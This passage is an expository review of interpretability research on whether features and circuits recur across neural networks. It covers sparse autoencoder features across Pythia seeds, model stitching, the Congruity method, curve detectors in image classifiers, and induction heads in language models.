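McCann looked for a rotation between nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The test used sparse autoencoders, in which an encoder determines which features are active and a decoder adds up one fixed direction for each active feature. Researchers often count a feature as common to two models if the decoder directions are close. McCann counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was above 0.5. In the middle layers, at least 98% of features had a match in another seed, and the best cosine averaged 0.91 to 0.93. In the last layer, only 62% had a match.

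McCann then used one seed's dictionary to reconstruct another seed's activations. A perfect reconstruction has an explained variance of 1, and guessing the mean activation every time gives 0. From the third layer on, the borrowed dictionary scored below 0. The next step was to find the orthogonal matrix that brings the two seeds' activations as close together as possible,

$$R=\underset{O^TO=I}{\arg\min}\;\lVert A_NO-A_1\rVert_F$$

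where $A_N$ and $A_1$ hold the centred activations of seed $N$ and of a reference seed on the same text. Once McCann had applied this single rotation, the borrowed dictionary scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations also appeared to be random. The squared distance between a rotation $R$ and the identity, $\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2$, is $2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, and a random rotation has a trace near 0, so with $d=512$ the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024}=32$. The average distance was 31.99, and the eigenvalues had the distribution expected of random rotations.

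These findings are hard to reconcile. If one seed represents a feature by the direction $v$ and another by $Rv$, with $R$ random, the cosine between the two directions should be close to 0. The decoder directions should therefore not match before the rotation, but they do, and McCann does not explain why. The dictionaries may have started training from the same random directions, many of which barely moved. Those directions would then match regardless of what the language models had learned.

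The improved reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a smaller model, McCann fed the dictionary random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the dictionary still explained 94% to 98% of the variance. A rotation could therefore restore most of the score by aligning the covariances, even if the individual features did not correspond. A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same words in both seeds. In Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation of feature activity between seeds from less than 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer.

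The smaller model was a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. For four pairs of seeds with the same input and output weights, McCann searched the architecture's symmetries for a way to align the remaining weights. The worst error never fell below 0.26, against a target of 0.001. The importance of each component correlated only moderately between seeds (0.52 to 0.69). So these seeds seem to differ by more than a change of coordinates, even though they behave almost identically.

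These results come from one independent researcher and from small models. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks others to scrutinize the claim that the rotations are random, and says that the account would be false if rotation failed to improve reconstruction in a pair of models with ten billion parameters or more. Replication should take little compute, since the original experiments ran in about nine hours on a consumer graphics card.

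### Function without a fixed representation

For two-layer linear networks, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, Braun and colleagues could work out exactly how similar we should expect the activations of two networks to be if they compute the same function. The hidden representation in these networks is $h=W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing the weights with $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the outputs unchanged but changes the hidden representation from $h$ to $Qh$. The researchers derived formulas for all the pairs of weight matrices that reach the lowest possible training error, and compared the representations these pairs produce.

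In one of Braun and colleagues' tasks, a network learns where items belong in a tree-like hierarchy. The inputs are random vectors and the targets encode positions in the tree. They picked out an optimal network whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted. The similarities between its activations have nothing to do with the hierarchy. They call such a representation task-agnostic, because the similarities depend on which of the optimal weights the network happens to have. If we also require the network to minimise either the overall size of its weights or the combined size of its hidden activations and output weights, the training data determine all the similarities, and the representation is task-specific.

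They then moved networks at random among the optimal solutions and applied two standard comparisons. One was linear regression from one network's activations to another's. Its success depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. A task-agnostic network can retain input information that the task does not require, so its activations predict those of many other networks well, including networks that compute a different function. The other comparison correlated the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. This correlation fluctuated unpredictably when a task-agnostic network was involved. Conversely, two networks can have the same $W_1$, and therefore identical hidden activations, but compute different functions because they differ in $W_2$.

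The activations of a nonlinear network can also change while its predicted labels stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its activations on 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any image in the training set.

Networks do not usually end up with elephants, and the linear theory suggests a reason. Neither good generalisation nor robustness to noisy inputs requires a task-specific representation, but robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

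$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right)$$

where the columns of $X$ are now the inputs and $c$ does not depend on the noise. The hidden activations amplify any noise in $W_2$, and $W_2$ amplifies any noise in $W_1$, so a robust network keeps both small. Training can have a similar effect without any noise. The digit network started from small weights and had a task-specific representation before Braun and colleagues altered it.

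When two networks trained from different seeds have similar representations, the training procedure may be responsible as well as the task. Networks can also have different representations and still use the same algorithm. For example, the elephant network multiplies its input by one matrix and the result by another, as every other two-layer linear network does.

### Stitching two networks together

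Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether the later layers of one network can work with the activations of another. We cut both networks, join the early layers of network 1 to the later layers of network 2 with a simple trainable map, and train only the map. If the combined network performs about as well as network 2, then the early layers of network 1 supply the information that the later layers of network 2 need. A linear map can undo a rotation or a rescaling, so these differences between the networks don't lower performance. A workshop paper, *Model Stitching*, extended the method to layers of different shapes, so we can compare networks with different architectures.

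One danger is that the map learns part of the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this by stitching from a randomly initialised network, much as researchers run sparse autoencoders on random networks. It also gives an upper bound on the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, the kind of similarity that CKA measures, so high alignment limits how large the error can be. However, stitching can also succeed between networks that have little in common.

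In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together image classifiers with very different biases. They also successfully stitched models trained on other tasks and other kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into networks trained to classify images. This probably works because, when the activations form one cluster for each class, the stitching map only has to move each cluster to the region that the later layers assign to that class. The clusters need not contain any information about why an image belongs to its class.

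The result also depends on the map's training objective. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares several. Training the map to produce the right labels, or to reproduce network 2's outputs, can make the test too easy to pass, because the map can exploit irregularities in how the networks reach their decisions. Training it to reproduce network 2's activations at the cut can make the test too hard to pass, because this penalises differences that don't affect the later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes matching the activations of every layer from the cut to the second-to-last.

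Stitching also does not account for a network's invariances, the changes to an input that do not affect its output. Suppose one classifier recognises bananas by colour and another by shape. The two cues coincide in ordinary photographs, so stitching may work perfectly. Showing that the classifiers use different mechanisms would require images that separate the cues, such as pictures of blue bananas. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes results like those of Smith and colleagues to this limitation.

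### Testing both networks against one algorithm

Researchers can use interchange interventions to compare two networks at the level of the algorithm. They test the same algorithm on both, searching each network for components that correspond to the algorithm's variables. If both networks pass, the algorithm is a candidate for their shared mechanism. The components can differ between the networks, so the method still works when their representations differ by a permutation or rotation, as long as the search covers directions as well as single neurons.

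Passing the test does not establish that two networks share a mechanism, because each may also pass with an incompatible algorithm, as the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues did. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) likewise call alignment with a proposed algorithm necessary but not sufficient. This condition becomes easier to satisfy as researchers allow more complicated mappings between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, the test cannot discriminate at all if all mappings are allowed.

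Failure is also hard to interpret, because two networks that both fail may share a third algorithm that nobody has proposed. Researchers have a reasonable idea of what to propose for indirect object identification, but Sun and Toneva note that it is hard even to write down a plausible candidate for predicting the next word of arbitrary text.

### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Trott suggests that "the same circuit" can mean several things, and that researchers should say which they have in mind. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by their function, gene expression, timing and connections even though no two brains are wired alike. Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond. For the copying circuit, they would support the following claims:

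- Functional: every model has heads that find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next.
- Developmental: these heads appear after about the same amount of training.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they depend on heads in an earlier layer that record the preceding word.
- Configurational: their weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights, or their activations have the same geometry.

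Trott regards this circuit as a promising case because earlier studies at least roughly support the first four claims. Those studies do not establish the fifth, which is difficult even to state because of the symmetries. Two heads can do the same thing with unrelated weights if their models' residual streams differ by a rotation, so a configurational claim needs a measure that ignores rotations.

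A circuit can therefore recur along some axes and not others. Trott's heads that attend to the preceding word were much more consistent across networks in their timing than in their layer. Consistent timing is little help to someone who wants to find such a head in a new model and remove it.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva propose a test that does not require anyone to write down an algorithm first. In their terms, an interpretation is an algorithmic description of a network, and an implementation is any network that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have exactly the same implementations. For approximate equivalence, they use the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

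Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples them:

1. In each network, find components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. Altering these gives variants that should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Draw two variants of network 1, $h_1$ and $h_1^*$, and two of network 2, $h_2$ and $h_2^*$.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly the best linear map turns the activations of one into those of the other, taking the worse of the two directions.
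4. Set $a=1$ if $h_1$ is at least as close to $h_1^*$ as to $h_2$, and $a=0$ otherwise. Set $b=1$ if $h_2$ is at least as close to $h_2^*$ as to $h_1$, and $b=0$ otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $n$ times and compute

$$\mathrm{Congruity}=1-\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(a_i+b_i)-1\right|$$

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant of one should be as close to the other network's variants as to other variants of its own network. Then $a$ and $b$ each equal 1 about half the time, their sum averages 1, and the score is 1. If variants of the same network are always closer to each other, the sum is 2 and the score is 0. However, the score depends only on the sum, so it is also 1 when $a$ is always 1 and $b$ is always 0. This could happen if network 1's variants were nearly identical and network 2's were scattered widely around them.

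Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for instance by testing whether neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount, or whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two, which Sun and Toneva describe as based on counting, look for duplicates without sorting. They wrote each algorithm in a language that compiles into transformer weights, then produced 100 variants of each compiled transformer using a training method that preserves the algorithm. The variants had two to six layers, differed greatly in width, and were all at least 96% accurate.

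Networks with the same algorithm scored high on Congruity. The average score was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between a network that sorts and one that counts. So in this experiment Congruity distinguished the six algorithms and gave higher scores to more similar ones. Its measure of similarity between activations is much like the regression that gave misleading results for the linear networks, but Congruity compares that similarity with the variation among implementations of one algorithm, which was large in this case.

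The next experiment tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on indirect object identification. According to earlier circuit analyses, GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task, and Pythia models of all sizes use another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads produce when the names in the sentence are swapped. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

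That agrees with the circuit analyses, but a test that only detected model family would give the same result, because GPT-2 and Pythia models also differ in training data and architecture. Ruling this out would require two models of the same family with different circuits, or models of different families with the same one. The variants are another weakness, because they change only components that do not matter and so stay close to the original in every part that does. Two seeds that used the same algorithm but represented its variables very differently might therefore get a low score. Sun and Toneva also found that two of the Pythia models each scored higher than the rest with one of the GPT-2 models, and could only guess at the reason.

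Congruity can also be used to compare tasks. Within GPT-2, the score between next-word prediction and naming a word's part of speech was 0.48 over all tokens. It was no different for articles and prepositions, but higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar. The 0.48 between these two tasks is higher than the 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, so a Congruity score means little by itself and is best compared with others from the same experiment.

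### Choosing the level of description

In the permutation experiment, whether two sorting networks share a mechanism depends on whether the final check counts as part of it. Sun and Toneva prove that some such choice is unavoidable, because without a fixed level of description, any two networks that give the same outputs count as having the same mechanism. The description "turn the input into the output" fits both. A more detailed description does not help if the level remains open, since a larger network could run both networks side by side and average their outputs, and each original would then be a legitimate simplification of it.

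In Congruity, the alterations that produce the variants set the level, even if nobody has described it. A coarse level also makes activations less informative. Let $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ be the greatest distances between any two implementations of interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$, and let $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ be the distance between the two networks' activations. Sun and Toneva show that

$$d_{\mathrm{interp}}(A_1,A_2)\le\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\mathrm{repr}}+\text{error terms}$$

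where the error terms cover differences in output and information that the activations fail to capture. "Sort, then check" has far more varied implementations than a description that specifies every head. Its $\kappa$ is therefore large, and even a $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ of zero guarantees little.

The choice of level can greatly change the evidence from recurrence. Suppose a sample contains six networks, each using a different one of the six algorithms, and someone proposes that a seventh network sorts the list and tests whether neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount. If the mechanism is "detect permutations", all six share it, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 7/8, or 0.88, that the seventh does too. If it is "sort, then check", four share it, and the rule gives 0.63. If the mechanism also specifies the kind of check, only one shares it, and the rule gives 0.25. The dispute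 over whether networks trained on modular addition use two algorithms, known as Clock and Pizza, or variants of one involves a similar choice.

The right level of description depends partly on which explanations are being compared. If A and B are two ways of checking a sorted list, counting the networks that sort gives no evidence for either. If A and B assign the same algorithm to different heads, researchers have to compare locations. The level has to be fine enough to separate A from B and coarse enough to ignore permutations and rotations. Researchers also have to choose it before counting, because otherwise they could raise or lower $k$ by redescribing the mechanism.

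## Curve detectors and other early features in image classifiers

The universality hypothesis comes from research on image classifiers, and its best-known examples are simple visual features such as curve detectors. Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position, and researchers usually count each filter as one neuron.

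### Matching neurons across four networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks that differed only in their initial weights. They used a slightly modified AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four networks reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy.

The researchers correlated each neuron's activations on the ImageNet validation images with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network, then paired the neurons both by best match and one-to-one. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Many neurons in later layers had no good match at all:

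| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The fourth layer has far fewer good matches than the first, even though it has four times as many candidates, which makes a good match by chance more likely. Correlation can miss some kinds of dependence, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about another's. The results were much the same.

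A neuron without a match may still represent something that the other network represents differently. For example, one network might use six neurons for faces and the other five, leaving one unmatched. To check, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons span the same subspaces in different networks, although the individual neurons differ. The evidence for this comes mainly from the first two layers, because predictions in the third to fifth layers were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know why.

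### Universality as a speculative claim

Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

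They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features in several architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks, and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. They suspected that the hypothesis was true but did not know whether these features were typical or exceptional.

Olah and colleagues did not regard correlations like those of Li and colleagues as conclusive, because neurons that detect different things can correlate strongly. For better evidence, researchers would need to characterise several features properly, find them in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

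Olah and colleagues thought research on circuits could continue without universality, but would have to concentrate on a few important models, much as anatomists would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals if every species had an unrelated anatomy. They also allowed for intermediate cases, where only some lessons carry over to a new model.

### Establishing a curve detector in one network

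The most thorough study of a single feature concerns ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a classifier with about 10,000 neurons. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, argued that each of them detects curves of a particular orientation. They concentrated on one neuron, number 379. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so it could conceivably be a clock detector. They tested their explanation in several ways:

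- They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they rewarded variety.
- Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation. This is probably an underestimate, because many of the other photographs turned out to contain subtle curves.
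- They drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and curvature. Some of these simple drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles activated it less, and its response grew as they rounded the corner.
- They rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. As its activation faded, that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

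The artificial curves also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

The weights provide a different kind of evidence. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each of the simpler curve detectors in the previous layer to each of the later ones. When the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve. At each point along the later neuron's preferred curve, small curves that run in the right direction excite the neuron, and small curves of the opposite orientation inhibit it. The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

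In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a network by hand to follow this algorithm. Its neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as InceptionV1's curve detectors, over a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the algorithm is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and InceptionV1's own weights are evidence that it uses the algorithm.

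All these tests were on InceptionV1, and none used recurrence. Recurrence would not have helped decide whether neuron 379 detects clocks or curves. Other networks trained on ImageNet learn from the same photographs of clocks, so their curve detectors would probably respond to clocks too, and both explanations would recur. The drawn curves separated the two explanations because they showed the curved shape without a clock.

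### The same features in other networks

There is much less evidence that other networks contain curve detectors. Olah and colleagues showed images that strongly activate apparently similar neurons in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, alongside images for InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues wrote that every vision model they had explored in detail contained curve detectors, and planned a separate article comparing models. Distill, the online journal that published the series, does not list such an article.

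The curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond slightly more to a curve if short lines stick out from it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues report the same preference in many other models, including ones trained on Places365. Researchers looking for curve detectors would not have selected for this preference, so its recurrence is less likely to result from their search, which makes the similarity across models more convincing. Nobody knows why the preference occurs. It may reflect common objects such as spoked wheels and clock faces with marks around the rim, or just be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

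In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues (2021) compared networks in more detail. They found fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other. This contrast often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Eight of the twenty neurons in the next layer that are most strongly connected to these detectors help detect boundaries.

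A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine neurons that already respond to contrasts in a particular direction, or it could place general detectors of fine texture on one side and of smooth texture on the other. InceptionV1's weights matched the second design. Schubert and colleagues split the incoming weights into two groups with a standard factorisation method, and found that one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation.

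Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, the neurons' incoming weights again split into a high-frequency and a low-frequency group. This evidence comes closer to what Olah and colleagues had asked for, because it compares how networks build a feature as well as what activates it. But it covers only a few networks, and Schubert and colleagues report only "candidate" detectors, for three orientations, in AlexNet trained on scenes.

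### Counting matches without choosing the feature first

These comparisons all started from a feature that someone had already noticed. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) instead searched whole networks for common neurons. Dravid and colleagues produced 1,600 images with an image generator and compared where in each image its neurons and those of several classifiers were active. Two neurons matched if each was among the other's five nearest neighbours. They called a generator neuron a "Rosetta neuron" if it had a match in every other network. Some of these neurons responded to edges and others to concepts such as faces. They also used the matches to guide the generator towards reproducing a given image, even a sketch or a cartoon, which suggests that the matches carry real information.

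The number of such matches still needs a baseline. Suppose two networks have $N$ neurons each and all the similarities between them are random numbers. A particular pair is each other's single nearest neighbour if its similarity is the highest of the $2N-1$ that involve either neuron. There are $N^2$ pairs, so the expected number of mutual nearest neighbours is

$$\frac{N^2}{2N-1}\approx\frac N2$$

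About half the neurons would then have a mutual nearest neighbour by chance, and allowing five neighbours makes the test even more lenient. Requiring matches in several networks makes it stricter. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the search to larger models. It gives examples of Rosetta neurons in four pairs of models of increasing size. Each pair consists of an image generator and a model trained on images with captions.

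In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for common features in the last layers of three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. ViT had learned to classify images, SigLIP had learned to match images with text, and DinoV2 had learned from unlabeled images. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder with a single dictionary of 6,144 features and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. At each training step, they encoded one model's activations and used the result to reconstruct the activations of all three.

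They first compared how often each feature was active in each model, using a score that is 1 if a feature is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1. Another group scored about 0.6, roughly the score of a feature that is active equally often in two models and absent from the third ($\log 2/\log 3\approx0.63$).

A feature can be active equally often in two models but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature that was active in one model was active in all three on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. Over the top 1,000, the average was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DinoV2. One of the shared features responded to curves, but the response was stronger in DinoV2, especially to large curves. DinoV2 also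 had features of its own, such as one that responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point.

The method favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct the activations of all three models reduces the training error more than one that helps with a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the features with those of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained separately on each model. Only 23% of the features for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for ViT had a counterpart in the separate autoencoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The rest may be real features that the separate autoencoders missed, or products of the joint training. The features that were most often active in all three models at once were more likely to have a counterpart.

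### How similarity changes with depth, training and new images

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured whole layers, so they did not have to choose individual features. For each of four convolutional architectures (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19), they compared networks trained from different random seeds. They mapped one network's activations onto the other's and measured how well the two correlated. They used three kinds of mapping: any linear map, only rotations and reflections, and only reorderings of the neurons.

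Similarity was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth under all three mappings. Rotations did nearly as well as arbitrary linear maps. Reordering neurons did worse, but better than it would if the choice of axes were arbitrary. When Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations before reordering them, the scores almost always fell. In ResNet18, the original scores were 10% to 202% higher than the rotated ones, depending on the layer. So networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar features in individual neurons, as well as similar activations overall.

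Untrained networks were less similar. With rotations allowed, training raised the average score by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half. Untrained networks therefore had about 41% of the trained networks' similarity in the first half, but only about 17% in the second. Most of the increase came during the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy stopped improving.

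Kapoor and colleagues also showed the trained networks 17 sets of unusual images, including photographs re-rendered in other artistic styles. The early layers remained about as similar as before, while the later layers diverged, most of all on the image sets that the networks classified least accurately. Similarity between two late layers on ordinary photographs therefore does not reliably predict their similarity on unfamiliar images.

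### Why early features recur

One explanation is that natural images force networks to learn these features. Edges, curves and blurred backgrounds are common in photographs of all kinds, which would explain why networks trained on scenes learn similar detectors. Labels do not seem to be essential, since Kapoor and colleagues found the same decline with depth and the same early convergence in a ResNet50 trained without them. Brains provide some evidence as well, since a reviewer of *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* pointed out that many earlier studies had found neurons sensitive to curved borders in V2 and V4, two areas of the visual cortex. But the reviewer noted that primate vision inspired convolutional networks, so the two are not entirely independent.

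The most direct test would be to train the same architecture on images without the relevant structure, but none of these studies includes it. Schubert and colleagues expect that high-low frequency detectors might not form in networks trained on some synthetic datasets. The 17 unusual image sets do not settle this, because Kapoor and colleagues used them only after training on ordinary photographs.

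Architecture also contributes. A convolutional layer applies the same local filters at every position, and its early layers are somewhat similar across seeds even before training. But convolution isn't necessary for the general pattern. Kapoor and colleagues found that similarity between seeds also declined with depth in vision transformers and also levelled off after the first epoch. Unlike in convolutional networks, however, a random rotation did not lower the reordering score, so the seeds did not share individual axes. This fits the earlier argument about symmetry, since ReLU ties features to particular neurons and the residual stream can often rotate freely. Architecture may therefore have less effect on whether a curve feature appears than on whether it appears in a single neuron.

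Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a different explanation, which is that hard tasks leave room for few solutions. They prove a result about two networks whose activations match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers. A ReLU neuron produces a bend in the next layer's activations where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove the bend. The layers can match on both sides of the ReLU only if the bends coincide, so each neuron that the task uses in one network must correspond to a single neuron in the other. If $d$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of neurons it must use to perform the task this well, then

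$$\text{share of matching neurons}\ge\frac md$$

If a task requires 64 neurons in a layer of 256, at least a quarter of the layer's neurons would match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, in networks with no spare neurons, if the last layers match, all the earlier layers do too. Ordinary classifiers usually have spare neurons, so these guarantees may be weak for them.

Kapoor and colleagues regard the timing as evidence against this kind of explanation. If the final solution forced networks to converge, they should keep growing more similar as they approach it, but their similarity levels off after the first epoch. This evidence is only suggestive, because a network learns a good deal about its task in one pass through ImageNet, and networks trained without labels also have a demanding task to learn. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their measures may miss later changes.

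The recurrence may partly reflect how researchers searched. Olah and colleagues started with features they had found in InceptionV1 and looked for similar ones elsewhere, and they did not report how many of InceptionV1's features they failed to find. This is a poor way to estimate how often features recur in general, but it casts less doubt on curve detectors, which passed many tests in one network and look very similar in others. Comparing only neurons can also make a feature seem absent when it is present. The ten curve neurons in InceptionV1 leave gaps in the range of orientations, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors for missing orientations.

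### Inferring something about a late layer

Match rates in the early layers of other networks are a poor guide to what to expect in a late layer. Suppose someone proposes an explanation of a neuron in the fourth layer of an AlexNet-style network, and no neuron in a network trained from another seed matches it. If the explanation is correct and the neuron is typical of those that Li and colleagues studied, the probability of finding no match was 0.92. Even if a wrong explanation could never have a match, this result would reduce the odds that the explanation is correct only slightly, multiplying them by 0.92. In the first layer, the same result would multiply them by 0.17. The absence of a match is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation of a first-layer neuron, but almost no reason to doubt one of a fourth-layer neuron.

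Finding a match in a late layer is more informative, provided that chance matches are rare and the test can distinguish the proposed feature from others that correlate with it. The three vision transformers show that even last layers can share features, and that the most important features are the most likely to be shared. But this gives no particular reason to expect a match for a minor feature, or for one active only on unusual images.

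## Induction heads and other attention circuits in language models

In language models, the closest counterpart to a curve detector is the induction head. When a model continues A B C D … A B C with D, this attention head copies the D from earlier in the sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers and found induction heads in every ordinary model with more than one layer. Later studies examine how much these heads contribute and whether other attention heads recur as reliably.

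### How an induction head finds what to copy

An attention head works out where to attend by comparing vectors. From the residual stream it computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is a key and $d$ is their length.

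After the four tokens "red fox ran red", the model should predict "fox". In an early layer, a previous-token head stores at position 2 the information that the preceding token was "red". In a later layer, the induction head at position 4 computes its query from the current token, "red", and its keys from the previous-token information stored at each position. The key at position 2 matches the query best, so the head copies "fox" from that position.

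This takes two layers because, in a single layer, the key at position 2 could depend only on "fox" and would not show that "red" came before it.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour alone. They give the model a sequence of random tokens repeated several times. An induction head has to attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't succeed by relying on which words usually go together.

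This definition doesn't require a previous-token head, and some networks may do without one. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. GPT-2 adds a code for each token's position to the residual stream. In the example, an earlier head at position 4 would attend to the matching "red" at position 1 and copy that position's code to position 4. The induction head would then shift the code forward by one and attend to position 2. A previous-token head changes the key at position 2, whereas pointer arithmetic changes the query at position 4. The induction head attends to "fox" and copies it in both cases, so the behavioural test can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

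An interchange intervention could distinguish a head that relies on a previous-token head from one that uses pointer arithmetic. Suppose we replace what the earlier heads wrote at position 2 with what they write there when the text begins "blue fox". The first kind of head should stop attending to position 2, while the second should keep attending to it.

Counting how many networks share a mechanism would be a bad way to decide which one GPT-2's induction heads use. In the small models that the same group had already analyzed, every induction head relied on a previous-token head. But models like these cannot use pointer arithmetic because, unlike GPT-2, they do not add positional information to the residual stream. They therefore do not belong in GPT-2's reference class for this question, however many of them agree.

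### The evidence from 34 models

The 34 models ranged from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Some had only attention layers, and the others also had MLP layers, which process each position separately. Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the average loss on the 50th token minus the average loss on the 500th.

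In every ordinary model with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 nats means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, while one-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump.

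To test the connection, the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token. This makes the previous-token head unnecessary, so a single layer should be enough. One-layer models with the change did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, but these covered only the small models. Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence like this:

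| Claim about in-context learning | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

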